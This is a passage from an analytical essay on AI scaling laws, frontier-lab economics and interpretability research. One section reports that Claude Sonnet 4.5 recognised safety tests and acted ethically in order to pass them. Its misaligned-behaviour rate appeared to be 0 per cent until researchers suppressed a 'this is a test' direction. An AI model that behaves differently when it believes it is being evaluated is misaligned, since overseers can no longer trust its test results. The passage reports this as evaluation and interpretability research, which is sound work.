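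The new fit gave $E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $\alpha$ = 0.348 and $\beta$ = 0.366. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. The paper also rounded the team's value of $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset.

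The same program had also produced an implausibly narrow margin of error for the exponent $a$, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

Running the earlier budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP through both versions of the formula shows how much the correction matters:

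| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.984 | 1.993 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 1.938 | 1.974 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.931 | 1.978 |

Correcting the 2022 constants changes the predicted best model from the one with 40 billion parameters to the one with 70 billion. It also shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model's advantage in predicted loss over the 280-billion-parameter model from 0.046 to 0.019. The larger model would then need about 1.6 times the compute to catch up, rather than 2.1 times.

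The main advice still held, because the other two methods did not depend on the faulty fit. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the reconstruction with more precise tools and again finds an exponent of about 0.50, with a margin of error more than forty times as wide as the original.

Developers now often ignore the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

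### From loss to abilities

The best-known forecast of a large run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve, $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, to the loss $L$ and training compute $C$ of models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and the prediction was almost exactly right. OpenAI said it needed this predictability because nobody can tune such a large run by trial and error. Developers can, however, carry some settings, such as the learning rate, over from small models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

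OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI used this case to show that some capabilities are still hard to predict.

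Later work suggests that OpenAI's programming forecast was one of the easier cases. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected existing results on predicting a model's performance on tasks from the loss of smaller models. The expected straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61 per cent may follow a more complicated curve, but a company would have to know which curve before it trained the large model.

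Some of the difficulty comes from how people score models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines multiple-choice tests, in which a model is marked correct if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, and the loss doesn't contain that information. Tests in which the model writes its own answer avoid this problem. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's method to such tests, and finds that the number of attempts the model gets at each problem affects how predictable the results are.

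### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Much of the recent gain in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward. Until late 2025 it had nothing like the forecasting methods of pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described it as "more art than science" and spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) trying to change that. They used an S-shaped curve:

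$R(C) = R_0 + \dfrac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$

$R(C)$ is the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solves after an amount $C$ of reinforcement learning. It starts at $R_0$ and levels off at $R_{\max}$. The model has made half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the forecast closely.

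This is an advance, but the forecast covers only a doubling of compute, while OpenAI had extended its loss curve by a factor of 10,000. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Lourie and colleagues' results for pre-training suggest that forecasting performance on a different kind of task would be harder.

The curves already help engineers choose between training methods. A method that is ahead early on can have a lower ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues could often tell this from the first part of a run. Many popular techniques changed the speed of learning but hardly affected the ceiling. One small fix raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that trains it round numbers slightly differently, and the fix was to use more precise arithmetic in the last layer.

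### What the curves leave out

Nobody has yet derived these curves from more basic principles in a way that works for real systems. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the structure of the data, the tasks, the architecture and the optimiser. No framework can reliably predict the exponent in advance for a realistic dataset and network, although Simon and colleagues see recent progress. For now, a company that changes its data or architecture has to train another series of small models and measure again.

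A formula can also fit well but leave out something important. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) refitted about 200 of the recovered Chinchilla data points, using separate terms for width and depth in place of the single term for model size. Their formula was off by only 0.4 per cent on average. They think that most layers of a language model do similar work and improve the result mainly by averaging out each other's errors, which would be an inefficient use of depth. The original formula alone gives no reason to suspect this, because its measure of model size, $N$, counts all parameters alike.

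Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave out much of what matters, because the loss alone does not show which abilities and behaviours will improve, get worse or stay the same. Chinchilla had the same training budget as Gopher and predicted text better. It was more accurate on most tests but did worse in formal logic and college mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, its score rose from 29.5 to 43.6 per cent, although earlier work had given little reason to expect such a gain from better modelling of text alone. Hoffmann and colleagues also had each model write 25,000 passages and measured their toxicity, which averaged 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla was no less toxic.

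### Are the returns shrinking?

Benchmark scores have kept rising, so the argument is mostly about how much compute each further gain takes. For loss, the answer is fairly clear. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, with compute split optimally between model size and training data, the part of the loss above the irreducible loss $E$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.178}$. Ten times the compute removes about a third of that part, and halving it takes almost 50 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.053, the next by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, while each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

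That calculation also assumes that the text never runs out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. None of their experiments repeated any text. If a company had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula predicts that the loss would remain about 0.076 above $E$ however large the model became.

People who expect further scaling to be worthwhile can accept all of this and reply that customers pay for a model's abilities, not its loss. According to the formula, Chinchilla's loss was at most a few hundredths lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Chinchilla had seen four times as much text, so leaked test questions could account for some of that gap, but the gap is large. If small improvements in loss can bring useful new abilities, models could keep gaining abilities steadily even as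 their loss improves by less and less. How often this happens is hard to predict, for the same reasons that abilities are hard to forecast.

Their other reply is that companies can now scale up reinforcement learning too. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used over ten times as much of it for its reasoning model o3 as for the previous one, o1. Such an increase adds relatively little to total compute when the starting amount is small. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pre-training. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by about a third, but a second tenfold increase more than triples it. Some of the rapid progress in reasoning may therefore have come from starting at a low level, an advantage that companies have only once.

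It is harder to tell whether this newer curve is already starting to level off. An S-shaped curve implies a ceiling, while a straight line against the logarithm of compute implies the same gain in points for every tenfold increase in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both to the same training runs, and both match well over the range of compute used for fitting. Beyond that range their predictions diverge, and which one is more accurate varies by run and benchmark. The slopes also depend on the training. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a run that used both mathematics and code had a slope of 9.52 points per unit of log compute, compared with 5.66 for the other run.

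Even a flattened curve does not necessarily mean that a model has learned all it can. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one model levelled off at 0.52 because of a rounding error in its last layer.

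## Why do companies not put explanation first?

Khatri and colleagues raised that model's ceiling by fixing the rounding error, so in this case a small piece of explanation paid off at once. General research into how networks learn rarely pays so quickly, and a company that did nothing else would have to stop improving its models in the meantime. The argument that no frontier company could afford this goes roughly as follows:

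1. A model keeps its lead over rival models for only weeks or months.
2. A company's revenue, and its ability to raise money, depend on having a leading model.
3. An explanation of how models work pays off late, if it pays off at all.
4. A published explanation helps rivals as much as it helps the company that found it.
5. So a company that stopped training to work on explanation would lose its lead, then its income, and in the end the means to continue the research.

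The argument holds even if everyone at these companies is careful and interested in science. A chief executive who badly wanted to understand the company's models would face the same problem.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

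Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these changes at the top mean little. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

A bigger difficulty is that the seven weeks refer to how long a single model leads, while the argument depends on how long a company does. Going by the dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI led for 216 days in 2025, from 16 April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Four OpenAI models held the lead in turn during that time (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro), none for more than 61 days.

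OpenAI kept that lead by releasing new models, which a company that stopped training couldn't do. A fairer test is to ignore a company's later releases and find the first rival model that did as well. GPT-5 would have stayed ahead of its rivals for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 matched o3's score after 84 days. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a company that stopped training would keep its lead for only about three months, though that is longer than seven weeks.

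### What the money depends on

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. To justify those valuations, they have to keep offering better models. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years. Frontier companies will have to make a profit on that investment, so they need to outpace their competitors and keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

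The $7 trillion is a forecast of spending across a whole industry, and companies could still cut their plans. Published revenue figures are also weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet had to publish accounts as listed companies, and the figures in the press often come from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources. Many are annualised, which means they are a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that earned $1 billion last month can report $12 billion a year, even if it earned far less over the past 12 months. Even an accurate total wouldn't show how many customers would leave if the company fell to second place.

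The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued to train new models without ever leading the index. Epoch AI found that every model at the top since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and at times by as many as 14.

Google lost its lead and recovered. Its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it up and sell it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts how Google then had to scramble to catch up. Google reached the top of the index in March 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could live on advertising while it caught up, an option OpenAI and Anthropic did not have.

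The claim about money is therefore too strong. A company with no other large source of income probably has to stay close to the frontier, but it doesn't have to be first, and nobody seems to know how close it needs to be.

### Late and uncertain returns

Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, says frontier companies focus on performance and don't necessarily have a complete scientific understanding of their technology. "The engineering of AI is way ahead," he says in *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, an article from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences. He has a stake in this, because the article argues that universities should work on understanding AI and he leads a project that does. The Simons Foundation launched the project, which has 17 principal investigators at 12 universities.

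Andrew Gordon Wilson told Goldblum and colleagues in a 2023 interview that long-term, open-ended research would be "hard to 'sell' to an industry manager" and hard to align with a company's short-term priorities. But he thought that companies and universities mostly complement each other, and that building ever bigger models suits companies' resources.

In April 2026 Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents, published a conversation with Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, who led the paper that predicts a scientific theory of deep learning. Simon hoped that today's separate results would combine into something like a comprehensive theory in the next decade or so. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, the lead would change more than 70 times in that decade.

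The size of the return is as uncertain as its timing. Josh Albrecht, one of Imbue's founders, said in the same conversation that theory might make things only 10 per cent more efficient. It might also show that the field has been approaching deep learning in entirely the wrong way. Even 10 per cent could be worth a great deal, since a tenth of Goldman Sachs's figure for average yearly spending is $140 billion, although much of that spending is presumably on things that a theory of training would not make cheaper.

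Some explanations are useful to companies much sooner. Simon told Imbue that the large companies have "massive science of scaling teams", which work out how each setting should change as a model grows. The company that does this best could have the better model after the next training run. Kanjun Qiu, Imbue's chief executive, and Simon compared this work with testing a small model of a bridge, because nobody can build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which version stands up. Understanding what would make a training run fail is worth more when the run is more expensive.

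Eva Silverstein, a physicist on Ganguli's project, hopes that understanding deep learning will lead to smaller networks. Extra connections cost money to run, and engineers can sometimes remove them after training. But they would have to know a lot more about how a network learns before they could predict which connections it can do without. A company would have a commercial reason to want that knowledge.

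The claim that returns come late applies more to a general theory than to explanation in general. A manager can defend work on a problem that will come up in the next training run much more easily than a ten-year project whose value might turn out to be 10 per cent.

### Who gains when an explanation is public

In 2022, Greg Yang and his colleagues published a method called μTransfer, which lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and convert it for a large one. The method comes from the mathematics of networks with infinitely wide layers, so theory has helped companies here. Simon says that developers used it a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that in various forms it is now part of how people think about scaling up models.

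μTransfer shows that rivals do benefit from a published explanation. That they benefit as much as the finder is less certain. A company can apply a result before publishing it, and a delay of a few months would be longer than most models stay in the lead. Each company also gains from what the others publish. If all of them published, all might be better off, but each would do better still by reading the others' papers and keeping its own results private.

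A company can keep an explanation secret, so the risk of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the research, but not a reason to avoid doing it. The Stanford article says that companies have little incentive and no obligation to share what they learn, and Ganguli speaks of "walls of secrecy" around them. Frontier companies may understand more about their models than they have published. Outsiders can't check or build on unpublished explanations, so these do little for a science of deep learning.

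Imbue funds Simon's research because it expects a public theory to help everyone, by making deep learning systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolise. Smaller companies have good reason to pay for that outcome, which a market leader has good reason to fear.

### A company that stops for a year

Suppose a company releases the best model in the world on 1 January, then moves all its researchers and computers to explanation for 12 months while still selling that model. Two measurements from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of how its position would change. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

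The calculation below assumes that the frontier keeps rising at the same speed without the company, that open-weight models stay 8 points behind the frontier, and that the company's model doesn't change. All figures are points above or below that model.

| Months since the stop | Best model in the world | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 3 | +3.5 | −4.5 |
| 6 | +7 | −1 |
| 9 | +10.5 | +2.5 |
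| 12 | +14 | +6 |

Open-weight models pass the company's model once the frontier has risen by 8 points, which takes 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). A gap of 7 points would take 6 months to close, and a gap of 11 would take 9.4. By the end of the year the frontier is 14 points ahead of the company's model, about the difference between o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, and GPT-5.

Customers might leave sooner than that. Epoch AI also measured the delay directly and got an average of four months, counting an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the delay was six months. The true delay may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

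A real case turned out similarly. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 the following January, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.4 in April, a little over eight months after GPT-5. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. The frontier had risen by 11.3 points, somewhat more than the 9.9 expected at a steady 14 points a year.

The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, open-weight models would need the whole year to catch up. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that progress would slow because one of the leading companies had dropped out.

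Restarting would be difficult, though less so than the 14-point gap suggests. The company could download the best open-weight model, if the licence allowed it, and start 8 points behind the frontier. As long as open-weight models keep up, a longer stop would not widen that 8-point gap. To catch up within another year, the company would have to gain 22 points while its rivals gained 14, which means improving 57 per cent faster than they did.

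Suppose the explanation made the company improve 10 per cent faster than its rivals every year. This is more generous than Albrecht's cautious case, which might mean a single 10 per cent saving. The company would then gain 1.4 points a year on the frontier and take almost six years to catch up, provided that no rival learned the explanation in the meantime. For a company that depends on selling its models, the argument against stopping completely is convincing.

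### A tenth instead of everything

Hardly anyone asks companies to put explanation first. Even Rahimi and Recht didn't want anyone to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closer. He told Mills that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve models, but his reason is safety, and he would presumably want this even if it didn't help anyone explain the models.

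People disagree about how much of a company's effort should go to explanation. If a company moved a tenth of its effort there and its progress fell by a tenth, it would lose 1.4 points a year, or about five weeks of progress at the frontier. A gap that small is hard to detect, since the margin of error for GPT-5 alone runs from 147.3 to 156.3. But the company could still lose first place, and the gap would grow to 2.8 points after two years.

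Progress might slow by much less than a tenth. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, using 10 per cent less compute in a training run increases the reducible part of the loss by only about 2 per cent. Researchers may be harder to spare than computers, because a company has a limited number of people who can work out why a network learns, and those people could probably also find ways to make it learn better.

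A defender of the companies could reply that competition also affects small decisions. If each company can gain a few weeks by doing slightly less work on explanation than its rivals, all of them will end up doing very little. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to companies that act alone. In the example of the year-long stop, the damage comes entirely from rivals that carry on. If all the companies moved a tenth of their effort to explanation, none would fall behind the others. They could fall behind only developers who refused to join in, including makers of open-weight models.

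Companies therefore can't afford to work only on explanation, at least if they depend on their models for income. This argument doesn't establish whether explanation should get 1 per cent of their resources or 20.

### Building models in order to study them

Some companies say they have to build frontier models to study them. Anthropic has argued that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to work on those problems. On this view, training the next model is part of the research and doesn't compete with it.

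This argument has some merit, because anyone who had studied only smaller models would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do badly on the Hindsight Neglect task.

But researchers don't need to own the best model to study a capable one. Open-weight models are only some months behind, so outsiders can examine every weight of a model about as capable as those frontier companies were selling half a year earlier. A lot of good research doesn't even require a model that capable. Zhang and colleagues used networks with fewer than two million parameters for their main random-labels experiment. Simon told Imbue that this is a promising time for theory partly because deep learning has become so accessible and methods for training large systems have settled down.

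How well the claim holds depends on the subject of the research. A company needs its newest model to study how that model behaves, particularly if it hasn't released the model to anyone else. An older or smaller model is often enough for research into why networks generalise or why the loss follows a power law.

The claim also doesn't cover what happens after the model is built. A company could build a frontier model to study it, then move nearly everyone on to the next one. The number of people who stay to study the finished model would be better evidence of the company's purpose than the model's place on the index.

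### Investors who are willing to wait

Investors have also recently funded several companies without a leading model. AMI Labs, which LeCun launched after leaving Meta, raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue, Transformer reports. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion.

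These sums show that some investors will pay for research years before it earns anything, at least when the founders are this well known. But they are small next to the cost of scaling, totalling just over $3 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the $1.4 trillion that Goldman Sachs's forecast implies for an average year.

The investors are also funding new kinds of systems rather than explanations of existing ones. AMI Labs and World Labs are developing world models, which learn to predict how the world changes and how actions affect it. Silver wants to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience rather than by imitating human data. LeCun doesn't believe that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI, so he has little reason to spend his investors' money on finding out why those models work as well as they do.

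Even patient investors follow trends. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

Unreasonable Labs is closer to explanation, but only in its method. It combines language models with symbolic reasoning, an older approach in which people could follow how a program reached its decisions. The company raised $13.5 million and markets its system as a way to generate scientific hypotheses. If one of these new methods works, its investors will own part of the company that has it. An explanation of the networks everyone already uses would be much harder to own, and so far the money for that has come from backers such as the Simons Foundation and Imbue, who want the results to be public.

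## Which kinds of understanding do companies pay for?

Companies that sell models also pay for some research to explain them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ people to study the inside of trained networks. An explanation may make training cheaper, help engineers correct a model's faults, or give evidence about whether a model is safe. Publishing the research can also help a company recruit scientists.

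Cheaper training is the easiest of these to defend in a budget meeting. μTransfer, for example, spares engineers the expense of testing learning rates on a huge model. But companies haven't always paid for the explanations they use. Kyunghyun Cho gave Goldblum and colleagues the example of vanishing gradients. To adjust an early layer, training works backwards from the loss, and every layer on the way multiplies the slope by some factor. If each factor is 0.5, less than a millionth of the slope is left after 20 layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Researchers identified the problem in the early 1990s, and Yoshua Bengio and Sepp Hochreiter studied it throughout the decade. Engineers now largely avoid it with shortcuts that add a layer's input $x$ to its output $f(x)$:

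$y = x + f(x), \qquad \dfrac{dy}{dx} = 1 + f'(x)$

The 1 lets the slope pass backward without shrinking. Researchers at Microsoft popularized these shortcuts in 2015, and transformers still use them. Companies have saved a great deal thanks to an explanation that was already about 20 years old by then and came mostly from universities.

### Reading the inside of Claude

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that working out what models are thinking seems like "a task of overriding importance". According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, Anthropic researchers had already traced hidden steps of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it planned ahead when writing poetry. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put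 into words, whether or not it does.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed table turns the list into scores for the next token. The lists in the middle layers are much harder to read. Gurnee and colleagues translate them with a method they call the Jacobian lens:

1. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change to the list at one position would change the final list at that position and at all later ones.
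2. They average this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts.
3. They apply the average effect to a list from that layer, then use the model's own table to turn the result into a ranking of words.

In symbols,

$J_\ell = \text{average of } \dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ for } t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$

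Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $W_U$ is the table, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the list would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. The average matters because a single prompt would not separate the words the model is generally disposed to output from the words it outputs in that prompt.

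In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the list with an equally large rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

This is less surprising than it sounds, since they had built the lens out of effects on speech. A better test compares the lens with everything else in the list. The researchers recorded how the model represented a concept and split that record in two. One part was a combination of 16 of the lens's word directions, and the other was the remainder. The first part typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength:

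| What the researchers swapped | How often the new word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the lens's space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

When they also kept the remainder from re-entering the lens's space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero. So a small part of what the model represents seems to account for nearly everything it can report.

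The model also seems to use that small part for some reasoning it doesn't write out. The researchers asked it to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. When the researchers suppressed the lens's space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

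Gurnee and colleagues compare all this with global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. They claim only a similarity of function and take no position on subjective experience. The brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, which have no direct counterpart in a transformer. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory and replied in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026).

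In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A more serious limit is that a model can use information that never appears in the lens. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared only when they asked what part of speech the next word would be. Someone auditing a model with the lens could therefore miss the automatic processing that makes up most of what the model does.

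### Correcting models and testing them

The same research produced a way to change a model's behaviour. The researchers argued that if a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved measurably better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

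A product team would want this kind of result because an explanation suggested a repair and the repair worked. But the experiment tested only one kind of fault, and ordinary training on examples of good behaviour is a cheap alternative.

Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its release had more immediate consequences. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team under Jack Lindsey used the difference between the model's internal responses to two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly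 8 per cent.

The correction was partial, and 8 per cent is not a precise measure of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Nanda and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether such a change reveals the model's real behaviour or is a side effect of interfering with the model. But the audit showed that Anthropic could not take a perfect score at face value, which it could hardly have learned from the score alone.

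### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team drew a broader lesson from the audit, in which the simplest tool had worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would use whatever partial understanding helps with particular safety problems. It calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

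Much of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent a good part of 2024 on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that a person can understand each feature. The team had measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original numbers and how few features that took. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful an autoencoder with a given score would be.

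The researchers learned more once they tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected a detector built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The method also worked poorly for making models unlearn things. It remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, though, it did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts.

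The team also listed obstacles to any complete account. When an experimenter disables one component of a network, others may compensate, which hides what the component normally does. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use other software, which adds more to explain. Nanda and colleagues still see ambitious work as one bet among several, but they think the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more elsewhere. They want every project to be tested on a task with a measurable result, and they allow about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for one.

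They say they want to make advanced AI go well, not improve Google's products, but their rules would also suit a manager who wants results before the next release. They want research to produce useful results within about ten years, and they most value work that does so in two to five.

### The case for a full account

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, but the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that if you don't know why a fix to a model works, you don't know when it will stop working. This is a good objection to the Sonnet 4.5 method. The engineers found a direction that worked on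 that model, but they can't be certain that the next model will represent tests in the same way.

Gao thinks full understanding can be measured well enough to make progress on it. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out who received something in a sentence. The circuit they found had over two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 in total. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse models, in which most weights are zero. These models can do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

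The comparison slightly favours the newer work, as Gao acknowledges, because his team built a model to be easy to explain, while the earlier researchers took an existing one. He also admits that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He sees this as plenty of room to improve, but a sceptical reader could equally conclude that a full explanation is still far away.

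One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. A model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao might accept a person who can look up the relevant part for each question, but to be certain of an answer, that person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. If Gao accepts answers that are well supported but not certain, the commenter saw little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, because it is more likely to apply to future models.

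In the discussion of the DeepMind post, another reader objected to planning science by its payoff, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before they had developed them. A third replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both may be right. The disagreement matters to a company because it has to decide how many people to put on each approach. Famous discoveries, like the steam engine, are a poor guide to that decision because accounts of them leave out the failures.

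Companies pay for some research with no quick return. OpenAI, for example, funded Gao's work even though it is a long way from applying to the company's most powerful models. OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

How much they pay is harder to find out, but OpenAI once made a promise that outsiders could try to check. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to that amount.

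According to one team member, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, the team actually received 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have started with that share and still kept its promise in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year.

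Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources said managers also routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In reply to Leike, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones, so the decision about money was also a preference for one kind of understanding over another.

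Later that year, The Decoder reported that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of computing resources for "safety measures". That pledge is much easier to meet than a promise to one research team, because it could include filters and routine testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* later reported that monitoring OpenAI's strongest models uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute that covers, and catching a model misbehaving doesn't explain why it did so.

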